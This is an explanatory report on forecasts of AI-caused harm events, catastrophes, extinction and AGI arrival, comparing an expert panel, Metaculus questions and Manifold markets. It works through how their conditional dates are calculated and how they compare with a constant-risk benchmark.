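The median expert's forecast implies a more than two in three chance that no such event will have happened by 2035. The unconditional forecast reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches about 81%. If the yearly risk is steady after 2035, that happens in about 2044 for experts and 2041 for superforecasters. The public's unconditional forecast does not reach 50% within the window.

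In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a government would first restrict an AI release. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The institute reports these probabilities without assuming that a restriction happens, whereas the harm event's median of 2035 assumes that the event happens. Comparing the two medians can therefore mislead readers into seeing a gap of five years. The years in which each event becomes as likely as not are about 14 years apart.

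The institute also reports why panellists disagreed about when a restriction would come. Those who expected one early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, and to powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected one late argued that companies' voluntary restraint replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release. The post lists the causes that panellists expected for the harm event, but gives no reasons for early or late dates.

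### The dates against constant risk

If a forecaster gives a 62% chance of an event by the end of 2050 and thinks the danger is the same every year, they must put the yearly chance at just under 4%. That is enough to calculate a conditional date, as the previous section explained. The next table gives this date for each group, counting from the time of the survey.

| Group | Chance by the end of 2050 | Quartiles under constant risk | Quartiles in the survey |
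|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62% | 2030, 2035, 2042 | 2031, 2035, – |
| Superforecasters | 70% | 2030, 2035, 2041 | 2031, 2035, – |
| Public | 35% | 2031, 2037, 2043 | – |

For experts, the constant-risk dates fall in late 2030 and late 2035. A reader who knew only the experts' 62% probability could have assumed constant risk and guessed their median date to within a year, so the reported dates add little information beyond that probability. Under constant risk, raising the probability from 62% to 70% moves the median by only about seven months, which explains why superforecasters gave the same dates as experts despite their higher probability.

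The first quartile is slightly later than constant risk would produce. If "by 2031" and "by 2035" mean by the end of those years, the experts' answers imply a yearly chance of about 3% until the end of 2031, 5% from 2032 to 2035 and 4% after that. This variation is too small to support a theory that the panel expects a dangerous period in the early 2030s. If the first quartile had been 2030 instead of 2031, the three figures would be 3.6%, 4.0% and 3.9%, which is almost flat, and people who forecast events decades away tend to think in round numbers rather than exact years.

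The dates rule out some views for a typical panellist. Suppose an expert put the overall chance at 62%, and thought that the danger was close to zero in 2026 and would grow steadily until 2050. That expert's first quartile would be 2036 and their median 2041, five or six years later than the survey's.

That view would have been unsurprising, because the panel expects AI to spread quickly. In Murphy and colleagues' first wave of adoption results, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and that driverless vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips. If each hour of use stayed equally dangerous, the yearly risk would rise severalfold within a few years.

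The risk may be flat because panellists expect safety to improve as use grows. Commenting on the risk of AI killing a tenth of humanity, some argued that warning events would lead to protective rules first, and smaller accidents might have the same effect on the risk of a harm event. Panellists may instead expect the danger to rise but be unsure how dangerous AI is. That uncertainty lowers the hazard rate over time, as the previous section showed, and could cancel out the rise. They may also have picked 2035 because it is a round number about ten years away. The published figures fit all three explanations.

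### Whose forecast is it?

The answers 62%, 2031 and 2035 are separate group medians, so the 31% for 2035 is only an estimate of a typical view. To find the median of the panellists' own unconditional forecasts, the institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers and then take the median of the products.

Experts can disagree widely even when their median forecast is near 60%. Murphy and colleagues report that in Wave 2, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

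If experts' opinions about the harm event are as widely spread, their dates would show little of the disagreement. Under constant risk, an expert who puts the probability of the event at 81% has a conditional median date in early 2034, and one who puts it at 30% has a conditional median date in 2037. The dates are less than four years apart, but the first expert gives a 48% chance of a harm event by the end of 2035 and the second gives 13%.

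The two published quartiles also make the panel look more certain than it is, because they describe a typical expert's uncertainty and leave out the disagreement between experts. For the forecast of working hours, the median expert's first and third quartiles were 9% and 28%. When Murphy and colleagues combined every expert's full distribution into one, the quartiles were 7% and 35%, a range almost one and a half times as wide. Across all such questions in the first three waves, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation.

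A combined distribution of this kind would be a useful addition to the harm forecast because it would show a planner how much of the panel's probability falls before 2031, which the separate medians can't do. It would be especially useful if each expert's dates were weighted by that expert's probability of the event. It would not necessarily be the most accurate forecast, since Murphy and colleagues cite statistical work showing that a blend of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated.

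### Repeating the question

The next survey, the tenth wave, ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, and dealt with AI's benefits: fewer deaths from disease, longer lives and economic growth. Judging by the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, it did not ask about the harm event again. Since September the institute has also published regular forecasts by AI models, but these cover the total harm from many incidents, so they can't be used to update the forecast for a single event that kills 50 people.

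The Forecasting Research Institute may still repeat the question, because it plans to start returning to old questions in the second year of the project. It has already done so once, in Wave 8, when it asked again how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Of the panellists who had also answered nine months before, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. The average among experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06, near the level of a "technology of the century" such as electricity.

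The institute can match each person's old and new answers, so if it ran a second harm forecast, it could separate changes of mind from changes in who responds. Readers would also need to allow for the time that had passed. If the panel answered again in June 2027, with no harm event in between and the same view of the yearly risk, the median expert's probability should fall from 62% to about 60%, and the conditional median should move from late 2035 to mid-2036. If the answers stayed the same instead, the panel would have become slightly more worried.

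### The same design for artificial general intelligence

Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included the two-part question on whether and when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post describes a harder test, in which AI beats the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

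The event here is agreement among the panel, so the question can be settled even if AGI has no sharp beginning. The date therefore also depends on who is on the panel and how quickly they are persuaded. If AGI arrived in 2045 and half the panel took three years to accept it, the correct answer would be 2048. A harm event leaves less room for this delay, although investigators might need months or years to establish that AI was responsible.

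The median expert gave an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100 and, if it does, quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 for its date. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results on June 2, 2026, under a heading that presented 2050 as the experts' median forecast without the condition, although their answers imply only about a 40% chance by then. If the probability is spread evenly between the second and third quartiles, the unconditional median is about 2057.

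The institute was more careful in its heading for the harm event, writing that experts and superforecasters think one is more likely than not by 2050. This follows from the 62% and 70% estimates without the conditional dates. An equally careful heading for AGI would have given the 80% chance before 2100 and the 40% chance by 2050.

The institute's summaries have drawn a complaint before. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to a post on Wave 5, which asked when AI would beat the institute's own forecasting benchmark, and argues that the post gives a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment maintains the official list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in their reputation, but the advice to check a headline against the underlying answers applies equally to the AGI result.

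The AGI median, like the harm date, is close to what a constant yearly chance would produce. An 80% chance of AGI between the survey and the end of 2099, with the same chance every year, gives quartiles of 2036, 2049 and 2068. The reported quartiles are closer together and imply a yearly chance of about 1.6% until the end of 2039, 2.6% from 2040 to 2065 and 2.0% for the rest of the century. The panel seems to consider AGI most likely to arrive in the middle decades of the century. Only the outer quartiles show this, which is a good reason to publish the third quartile for the harm event as well.

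The panel's conditional median is 2035 for a harm event and 2050 for AGI, but much of that gap comes from the questions' different time windows. The harm window closes at the end of 2050, and the AGI window closes half a century later. If the AGI question had also stopped in 2050, its median would be the original first quartile, 2039, about four years after the harm median.

The probabilities differ more. The panel's medians imply a 62% chance of a harm event by the end of 2050 and about a 40% chance of agreement by then that AGI exists. Anyone who held both views would have to give at least a 22% chance that AI will have caused a major harm event by that date while most of the panel still doesn't think AGI has arrived. Panellists most often named cyberattacks and errors in infrastructure software as causes, and neither requires a system that can outperform professionals in every occupation.

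## Dates from forecasting platforms and prediction markets

The expert panel answered its harm question once, during three weeks in 2026. Forecasting websites keep a question open for years and let people revise their answers at any time. The Metaculus question mentioned earlier, on the date of an AI catastrophe this century, has been open since 2019. It defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, within five years, mainly because of deployed AI systems. For the panel's harm event, 50 deaths were enough.

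### An AI catastrophe this century

In early 2025, when 161 people had answered the question on Metaculus, the quartiles were July 2029, June 2036 and January 2051. Later that year, with 164 forecasters, the median was October 2036, only four months later.

The most likely years are earlier than the median. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, puts the peak of the group's probability curve between 2027 and 2030. Part of this shape may come from how people enter forecasts on Metaculus. They build a curve from up to five bell-shaped pieces, each with its peak in the middle, so someone who thinks the danger is greatest today and falls from now on can't easily draw that.

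To estimate how likely an AI-caused catastrophe is, the LessWrong post multiplies two other Metaculus forecasts. In early 2025, forecasters gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within five years at some point this century. They gave a 40% chance that AI would be the main cause if such a fall happened. The product is 13.2%, and the resulting dates are as follows.

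| By | Share of the conditional distribution | Unconditional forecast | Date if the risk were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2029 | 25% | 3.3% | 2042 |
| June 2036 | 50% | 6.6% | 2061 |
| January 2051 | 75% | 9.9% | 2080 |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 13.2% | – |

The chance of a catastrophe by the median date is therefore less than 7%, and it has since fallen. In late 2025, the forecast on Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), the first of the two linked questions, was 35%. By 2026, Metaculus forecasters had lowered the chance that AI would be the cause to 25%. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and about half of that, 4% to 5%, by October 2036.

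These products are rough. In early 2025, the middle half of individual forecasts ran from 14% to 52% on the first question and from 15% to 75% on the second. Multiplying the two low ends gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying the two high ends gives 39%. Different people also answer each question, and a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the series, warns that this can make Metaculus forecasts on related questions inconsistent. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible may skip the question about its date, or may answer it and count as much as someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely.

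The forecasts are also higher than the expert panel's. Three quarters of the conditional distribution falls before 2051, so the newer product implies a 6–7% chance by then. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave about 2% for a catastrophe of the same size by 2050.

The last column of the table gives the constant-hazard benchmark. At an occurrence probability of 13%, constant risk would put the median in 2061, 25 years later than the Metaculus median of 2036. Constant risk would give a median of 2036 only if the probability of a catastrophe were 99%. The Metaculus date therefore reflects forecasters' beliefs about timing, whereas the panel's date for its harm event added little information beyond its probability. Combined with the 13% probability, the Metaculus date implies a yearly risk of about 0.7% until mid-2029, 0.5% until mid-2036, 0.25% until 2051 and less than 0.1% for the rest of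 the century.

Forecasters who give such dates may expect safety to improve, or may be unsure whether AI is dangerous. Suppose someone gives an 87% chance that no AI catastrophe can ever happen and a 13% chance that one can, with a 6% probability each year. That person's quartiles would be 2029, 2036 and 2047, almost the same as the group's.

Forecasts of AI progress are another reason to favor early dates. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters gave even odds that the first general AI system would arrive by November 2030. If most of the danger comes in the years after such a system appears, most of the risk falls within the next decade or two.

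### Extinction, with a longer window

In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave quartiles of November 2032, March 2046 and January 2101 for when the last human will die if AI causes extinction before 2300. The median is ten years later than the median for a catastrophe. One could infer that forecasters expect AI to become capable of killing a tenth of humanity about a decade before it can kill everyone.

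Most of the gap comes from the questions' different time windows. The extinction question runs for two centuries longer, and a quarter of its distribution falls after 2100. If it had also closed in 2100, only the first three quarters would remain, and the new median would be the old 37.5% point. That point falls in 2039 if the probability is spread evenly between the first quartile and the median, which would shrink the gap from ten years to about three.

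The most likely dates support this. Closing a forecast window early removes the later years, but it doesn't move the most likely date unless that date is in the years removed. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* puts the most likely date for extinction in mid-2031, between one and four years after the one for a catastrophe. Even this small difference may be weak evidence about AI's abilities, because the last human could die years after the death toll reaches a tenth of the population, the threshold for a catastrophe.

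The window continues to affect the figures as forecasters revise them. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a related Metaculus question. According to the summary beside it, the upper quartile for extinction had moved from 2101 to 2084 by November 2025, while the median had barely changed, at July 2046. Forecasters had become more confident that extinction would come this century if it came at all, but the median alone didn't show this change.

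If the risk were constant, the median would be around 2160, so this group also expects most of the risk to come early. In late 2025, forecasters on lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) put the chance of near-extinction at only 2%. About two thirds of the pre-2100 part of the date distribution falls before 2046, so the two forecasts together imply a chance of a little over 1% by then.

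### Markets that price a series of deadlines

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a share costs 25% of what it pays, the price corresponds to a 25% chance. Manifold, the site with the most markets on AI disasters, uses a play currency called mana. Metaculus collects probabilities directly and has no trading.

Market creators usually split a question about a date into a series of deadlines, each with its own price. The market introduced earlier, on an AI incident with $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths, has a price for each year from 2025 to 2030. Dividing each price by the 2030 price gives the distribution of the incident's date, conditional on its happening by the end of 2030.

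| By the end of | Price in mid-2025 | Price in October 2025 | Share of the conditional distribution, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% | 11% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% | 35% |
| 2027 | 45% | 45% | 63% |
| 2028 | 53% | 54% | 76% |
| 2029 | 55% | 62% | 87% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% | 100% |

In October the conditional quartiles fell in mid-2026, mid-2027 and late 2028. The unconditional median was about a year later than the conditional one, around July 2028. Constant risk would have put the conditional median in August 2027, so the traders' date, unlike the Metaculus forecasters', follows almost entirely from their probability and the window.

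The probabilities for individual years are much less reliable than the overall shape. The mid-2025 prices imply that, if no incident had happened before 2029, there would be a 4% chance of one in 2029 and a 36% chance in 2030. Such a jump is hard to explain. A trader who noticed it could have bought shares in the 2029 deadline, whose price had risen by seven points by October. But only about 70 people had ever traded in *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, and just one joined between mid-2025 and October. The price for 2026 still fell by nine points over that period, which moved the conditional first quartile from February to July of that year.

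The creator plans to cancel a given year's market if the only incidents up to then are borderline. The 2026 market could therefore end without an answer and the 2027 market with a yes, so the prices don't quite describe one continuous distribution. Commenters have already raised hard cases, including whether the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled computers around the world in 2024 would count if a chatbot had written the code. The creator was reluctant to blame the AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code.

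Another trader objected that cancelling would take back profits people had earned by trading, and suggested paying out a percentage instead. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends this for ambiguous outcomes, so an event might count as 75% yes. That would be fairer to traders, but a price of 45% would no longer simply mean a 45% chance that the event happens.

The market's prices are far above the panel's forecasts. The market gave a 71% chance of an incident by the end of 2030, while the panel's medians imply a 15.5% chance of a harm event by 2031. The panel's threshold for deaths was lower than the market's, at 50, so the most obvious explanation for the gap is its financial threshold, which was a hundred times as high. Two Metaculus forecasts show how much difference a threshold can make. In *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*,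 forecasters gave an 80% chance of a malfunction that kills 100 people or costs $1 billion, but a 25% chance of one that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion.

### Markets with a "never" option

A market creator can also list several periods and "never" as the possible answers, so a single forecast covers both whether the event will happen and when. Exactly one answer wins, so the prices have to add up to 100%. One example is Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, where the event is at least a million deaths from AI acting in ways its operators could not reasonably have predicted.

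| Deadline | Price of the answer | Running total | Share of the conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 2035 | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 2040 | 5% | 15% | 19% |
| 2045 | 7% | 22% | 28% |
| 2050 | 14% | 36% | 46% |
| 2075 | 11% | 47% | 60% |
| 2100 | 31% | 78% | 100% |
| Never | 22% | 100% | – |

The probability that the disaster ever happens is the combined probability of every answer except "never", which is 78%. The conditional median, which assumes the disaster happens, is about 2057. The unconditional median, which includes "never", is about 2077. If the disaster never happens, the people who chose "never" win, so no one has to cancel the market.

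These prices are consistent with one another but may still be a poor forecast. They imply an average risk of 2.8 percentage points per year from 2045 to 2049, 0.4 from 2050 to 2074, and 1.2 from 2075 to 2099. It would be odd for the risk to drop for 25 years and then rise again. Only eight people had traded, and their 78% probability of a million deaths is hard to reconcile with the 9% probability of a catastrophe implied by much larger groups on Metaculus.

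Prices in separate markets on related events can be inconsistent. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found a price of 56% for an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people before 2029 and 55% for one that kills at least 1,000, although the larger disaster can't be more likely. On another Manifold market, a commenter noticed that human extinction from any cause had a lower price than extinction caused by AI.

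Such errors can greatly change a conditional date. In early 2025, separate markets on AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all had prices of 12% or 13%. Two markets with a 2030 deadline had prices of 5% and 13%. Dividing the 5% price by the 2150 market's 13% gives a 38% chance that extinction comes before 2030, if it comes by 2150. Using the other 2030 market's price gives 100%.

### The rewards for a good date

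Forecasters have little incentive to think hard about a conditional date, mainly because the condition will probably fail. When a condition turns out to be false, Metaculus annuls the question and nobody receives a score. The catastrophe-date question predates the annulment rule and would be labeled "ambiguous" instead, with the same effect. If the chance of a catastrophe is 9%, a forecast of its date has a 91% chance of going unscored.

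Metaculus scores a date forecast by the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the day the event happened. This is a proper scoring rule, like those behind the panel's prizes, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Annulling the question if no catastrophe happens doesn't change which forecast is best, but it reduces the expected reward for finding it.

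Averaging over time reduces the reward further. According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the planned life of a question, and if the event settles the question early, the remaining time counts as zero. The FAQ gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which a landing could settle at any time but which can resolve "no" only at the deadline. Without the zeros, forecasters could benefit from entering nearly 100% at first and lowering their forecast later, since only a "yes" could end the question early.

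The catastrophe-date question is due to stay open for more than 80 years. Suppose a forecaster joined at the start of 2025 with the best possible forecast, and a catastrophe happened in mid-2036. The forecast would have been in place for 11.5 of 80.5 years, which would reduce the maximum score of 183 to 26. The 91% chance of annulment lowers the expected score to between two and three points. Metaculus also offers no prize money or medals for question series, only a leaderboard.

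The same delay can discourage traders from correcting prices. Suppose the price of extinction by 2100 is 13%. Someone certain that it won't happen can pay 87 mana for a "no" share and receive 100 in 2100, a return of 0.2% a year. Almost any other bet pays better. Scrooge McDuck, who created several Manifold markets on AI disasters, makes this point in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* and concludes that prices on extinction behave more like opinion polls. If few people find it worthwhile to correct a price, it can stay wrong for years.

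A market with a close deadline avoids the delay. Traders in Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, for example, can expect payment within months, because the market covers incidents in 2026. The incidents must cost more than $100 million, and the market's price was 25% at one point during the year. But a one-year market doesn't show how the risk is spread over later years, which a conditional date is meant to describe.

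### Bets on extinction

Traders who correctly bet on human extinction wouldn't be alive to collect, so only a bet on "no" can pay out. This should push the price of "yes" below the probability traders assign to extinction. The low return on "no" weakens this effect, especially for distant deadlines, so the size of the bias probably varies by date. Calculating a conditional date requires dividing one price by another, which doesn't cancel out the bias.

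Traders may be unable to collect their winnings even after a disaster well short of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone, made this point about a Manifold market on AI killing half a billion people. He pointed out that traders are betting on the narrower case in which AI kills that many people and Manifold can still pay out. A commenter on another Manifold market, about AI killing a billion people, doubted that many traders expect the site to survive such an event.

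Yudkowsky designed a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030 so that pessimists could benefit from being right while still alive. It ends in 2027 without an answer, and Manifold then returns everyone's stakes. Until then, gains and losses count towards each trader's wealth, so someone who buys "yes" at 13% and sells at 20% has extra mana to use in other markets.

Traders in this market profit by predicting its price. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% but expects frightening news to push the price to 20% should buy. If future traders will be well informed, today's price may still be a fair estimate of the risk, because a sensible person's probability today should equal the average of what they expect to believe later. But no payment depends on whether humanity survives, so nothing ties the last price before the market closes to the actual risk. *Probability of AI-Caused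 Disaster* compares this market, at 13%, with an ordinary one on nearly the same event, at 5%. The post suggests that the bias towards "no" may explain part of the gap, and that people who share Yudkowsky's views may be more likely to find and trade in his market. The first explanation is a reason to believe the higher price, and the second is a reason to believe the lower one.

Another approach is to make a market that pays out only if humanity survives. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, the creator promises to poll experts in 2100 on how likely AI-caused extinction before 2075 was, judged from 2023. The price was 38%, with 17 traders. This design avoids owing payments to people killed in an extinction, but traders must wait until 2100, and the experts will answer knowing that humanity survived. One trader also asked what would happen if the creator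 died before then.

A pessimist can also be paid in advance. In a bet that Econlib (2017) published, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky has to repay a larger sum if the world has not ended by 2030. This works like a loan that is forgiven if the world ends. The terms are a poor guide to Yudkowsky's beliefs. He wrote in the comments that they did not necessarily express a strong view about the date, and joked about taking advantage of Caplan's habit of winning bets. A reader would also have to separate the pessimist's probability from the interest on the loan.

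Scrooge McDuck prefers markets on a range of smaller death tolls to markets on extinction, because the winners can collect. The reasoning is that disasters such as epidemics and wars follow a regular pattern, with many small ones for each very large one, so prices for small AI disasters should help people estimate the chance of large ones. Yudkowsky expects no such pattern because AI might kill few people until it is able to kill everyone. If that is right, prices for disasters that kill thousands would provide little information about extinction, and the dates of those disasters would provide even less.

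### Continuous updating and open reasoning

Defenders of forecasting platforms can answer that the platforms' figures are useful even if nobody trusts the exact level. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* argues that a significant change in a forecast is informative in itself. If governments signed a treaty on AI and the forecast risk fell, that would suggest the treaty was helping. A one-time expert survey can't show such a change. Platforms also let forecasters explain their reasons in public and challenge each other's.

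Forecasts on popular questions do change substantially. During 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system moved from February 2033 to November 2030, on a question with about 1,900 forecasters and more than 650 comments. The forecast that AI would be the cause of a global catastrophe fell from 40% in early 2025 to 25% in 2026, on a Metaculus question with 468 forecasters.

The catastrophe-date question on Metaculus has attracted far less attention. In 2025, six years after it opened, it had only 17 comments, and three people joined it during most of that year. Old forecasts remain in place until the forecasters change them. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, but that helps little when there are so few of them.

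When forecasters don't update their forecasts, a conditional date comes out too early, because the old forecasts keep probability on years that have already passed. With the group's quartiles and no new information, each year that passes without the event should move the median about a year later. Yet by early 2025 the group's median had stayed between 2035 and 2037 for more than a year, probably in part because there were too few new predictions, according to the LessWrong post. If a treaty postponed the danger by a decade, this median might take years to reflect it.

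## Dates worked out from other forecasts

In many surveys, forecasters estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is but not when it would happen. Readers can often work out a conditional date from the answers. If the forecasters gave probabilities for several different years, this takes a single division. If they gave only a risk for each possible arrival date of AGI, or one risk for a five-year period, the calculation requires assumptions that the forecasters didn't state.

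### Dividing by the last probability

A forecaster answers a fixed-year question by giving the probability that the event will have happened by a given year. When a forecaster answers for several years, the answer for the latest year is the occurrence probability for the window ending in that year. Dividing each earlier year's answer by it gives the conditional distribution, as with the prediction-market prices in the previous section.

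An early example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. One question was about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median probabilities for superforecasters and for the 30 AI experts who answered.

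| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: probability | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: share of the conditional distribution | 0.5% | 34% | 100% |
| AI experts: probability | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts: share of the conditional distribution | 3% | 42% | 100% |

Both groups put less than half of the distribution before 2050, so both conditional medians fall in the second half of the century. The exact years depend on how the remaining probability is distributed. If it is spread evenly from 2051 to 2100, the medians are about 2062 for superforecasters and 2058 for experts. If the yearly risk stays at its level in the 2030s and 2040s until the remaining probability runs out, they are about 2060 and 2055. Asking forecasters about 2075 as well would have narrowed the range.

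These dates are close to the constant-hazard benchmark, which is 2061 for superforecasters and 2060 for experts. But the superforecasters' answers imply that the risk rises after 2030, from a yearly chance of about 0.001% to almost thirty times that over the following two decades. This barely changes the median date because the low-risk period covers only eight of the 78 years.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for questions about years after 2030 it rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers. The 20% of forecasters who did this best gave lower probabilities than the rest, and their answers imply later dates, about 2067 for superforecasters (only 16 people) and 2070 for AI experts (only five). As Hadshar points out, there is too little evidence to show that people who predict others' answers well also predict the distant future well.

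Tournament participants also forecast extinction, defined as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. Superforecasters gave it a 0.03% chance by 2050 and a 0.38% chance by 2100, which implies a median date of about 2073. The experts gave 1.1% and 3%, which implies a median of about 2061. These medians are later than those for a catastrophe by about 11 years for superforecasters and three years for experts. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Metaculus' two dates because both tournament questions end in 2100.

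### The same date at five times the risk

The 2026 expert panel answered fixed-year questions about a catastrophe of the same size for each of two Forecasting Research Institute scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert answered as follows.

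| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: probability | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Slow progress: share of the conditional distribution | 4% | 50% | 100% |
| Rapid progress: probability | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid progress: share of the conditional distribution | 10% | 50% | 100% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 and by 2100. The median date if a catastrophe happens is 2050 in both scenarios, because it depends on the 2050 probability divided by the 2100 probability, and the factor of five cancels. Only the 2030 probability rises by a different factor, about twelve, which moves the first quartile from 2040 to 2038. The median is also 2050 for a forecaster who is unsure which scenario will happen, whatever probability they give each one.

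The median of 2050 is about 13 years earlier than it would be if the yearly risk were constant, so the panel expects that risk to decline later in the century. If progress is rapid, the panel's answers imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% afterwards.

That forecast is strange for a world in which machines outperform the best humans by 2030, because half of the risk still lies more than twenty years after that point. Panellists on both sides of the debate argued that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, so the danger might be expected to peak in the first few years. The panellists may think that catastrophes need long preparation, or that AI systems will remain dangerous for generations. They may also have chosen a figure for 2050 and doubled it for 2100.

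Rounding alone could shift the date considerably. If the rapid-progress answer for 2050 had been 6% instead of 5%, the median would have been 2046, and at 4% it would have been 2059. Someone hesitating between 4% and 6% probably doesn't realise that the choice moves their implied date by 13 years.

Dividing one group median by another is also only a shortcut. When the institute calculated how much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI, it instead took each panellist's ratio and then the median of those ratios, which was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Doing the same with the answers for 2050 and 2100 would show how the panellists' implied dates vary.

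### Why Metaculus forecasters answered 2036

Metaculus forecasters, who gave the date directly, put the median for a similar catastrophe in 2036. If the panel's risk is spread evenly between 2031 and 2050, only 16% of its conditional distribution falls before that date with slow progress, and 21% with rapid progress, compared with half of the Metaculus distribution.

Both questions' windows close at the end of the century, so the windows can't explain the gap. The definitions are also nearly the same. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, the Metaculus series counts a fall in population rather than deaths. Births would partly offset the deaths, so the Metaculus event is slightly more severe than the panel's, but that is no reason to expect it 14 years sooner.

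The age of the forecasts doesn't explain the differences between their dates either. The dates from the tournament's 2022 forecasts are eight to twelve years later than those from the panel's 2026 forecasts, which could mean that experts have become more worried about the near future. But most of the Metaculus forecasts are also older than the panel's, and their median date is earlier.

Metaculus forecasters expect general AI much sooner than the panel does, with even odds by late 2030. This probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the panel still gives a date of 2050 in its rapid scenario, which assumes extremely capable AI by 2030. The two groups also seem to disagree about how long after that a catastrophe would happen.

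The form of the question may also matter. People asked to name a date have to imagine a catastrophe, and the easiest one to imagine may involve AI systems a few years more advanced than today's, whereas people asked for a probability by 2100 have to consider the whole century. The answers are also combined differently. The panel's date is calculated from median probabilities, so the most worried experts hardly affect it. If those experts also expect an early catastrophe, weighting each panellist's dates by the probability they give to a catastrophe would move the panel's date closer to 2036. Separating these explanations would require asking the same people both forms of the question.

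### Reversing a forecast with Bayes' rule

Some forecasters have estimated how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived in one period or another. Such an estimate answers the question "If AGI arrives in the 2030s, how likely is a catastrophe?" A conditional date needs the reverse: if there is a catastrophe, how likely is it that AGI arrived in the 2030s? Bayes' rule turns one into the other, provided that the forecaster also gives a probability for each arrival period:

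share of catastrophes from a period = (probability that AGI arrives in it × risk if it does) / sum of these products over all periods

One forecaster has published both the chance that AGI arrives in each period and the risk of existential catastrophe if it arrives then. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term prospects through extinction or some other permanent loss. The forecaster thinks the risk would fall from 65% if AGI came before 2025 to 45% if it came after 2060, because more time would allow more safety research. For the 2030s, the forecaster gives a 28% chance that AGI arrives and a 55% risk of catastrophe if it does, so the chance of both is 15.4%. Adding the results for all periods gives a 50.45% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happens, the chance that AGI arrived in the 2030s is therefore 15.4% divided by 50.45%, or about 31%.

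Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) collects forecasts for the same periods, and the risk falls much more steeply. As of November 2025, the forecasts ranged from 50% for the earliest periods to 15% for the latest. The page doesn't give arrival probabilities, so the next table uses the individual forecaster's arrival probabilities for both sets of risk forecasts.

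| AGI arrives | Probability | Forecaster's risk | Share of catastrophes | Metaculus risk | Share of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 2025–2029 | 8% | 60% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 55% | 31% | 28% | 36% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 16% | 18% |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 45% | 34% | 15% | 26% |

The median arrival date is 2050 without assuming a catastrophe. In the futures that end in catastrophe, it is 2047 using the forecaster's own risk estimates and 2038 using those from Metaculus. The Metaculus estimates move the date further because their risk declines steeply, while the forecaster's declines gently.

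The risks affect the date only through the ratio of early to late risk, which is 1.4 for the forecaster and 3.3 for Metaculus. If the forecaster had given risks of 6.5% to 4.5% instead of 65% to 45%, the overall probability of catastrophe would be 5% instead of 50%, but the median would still be 2047.

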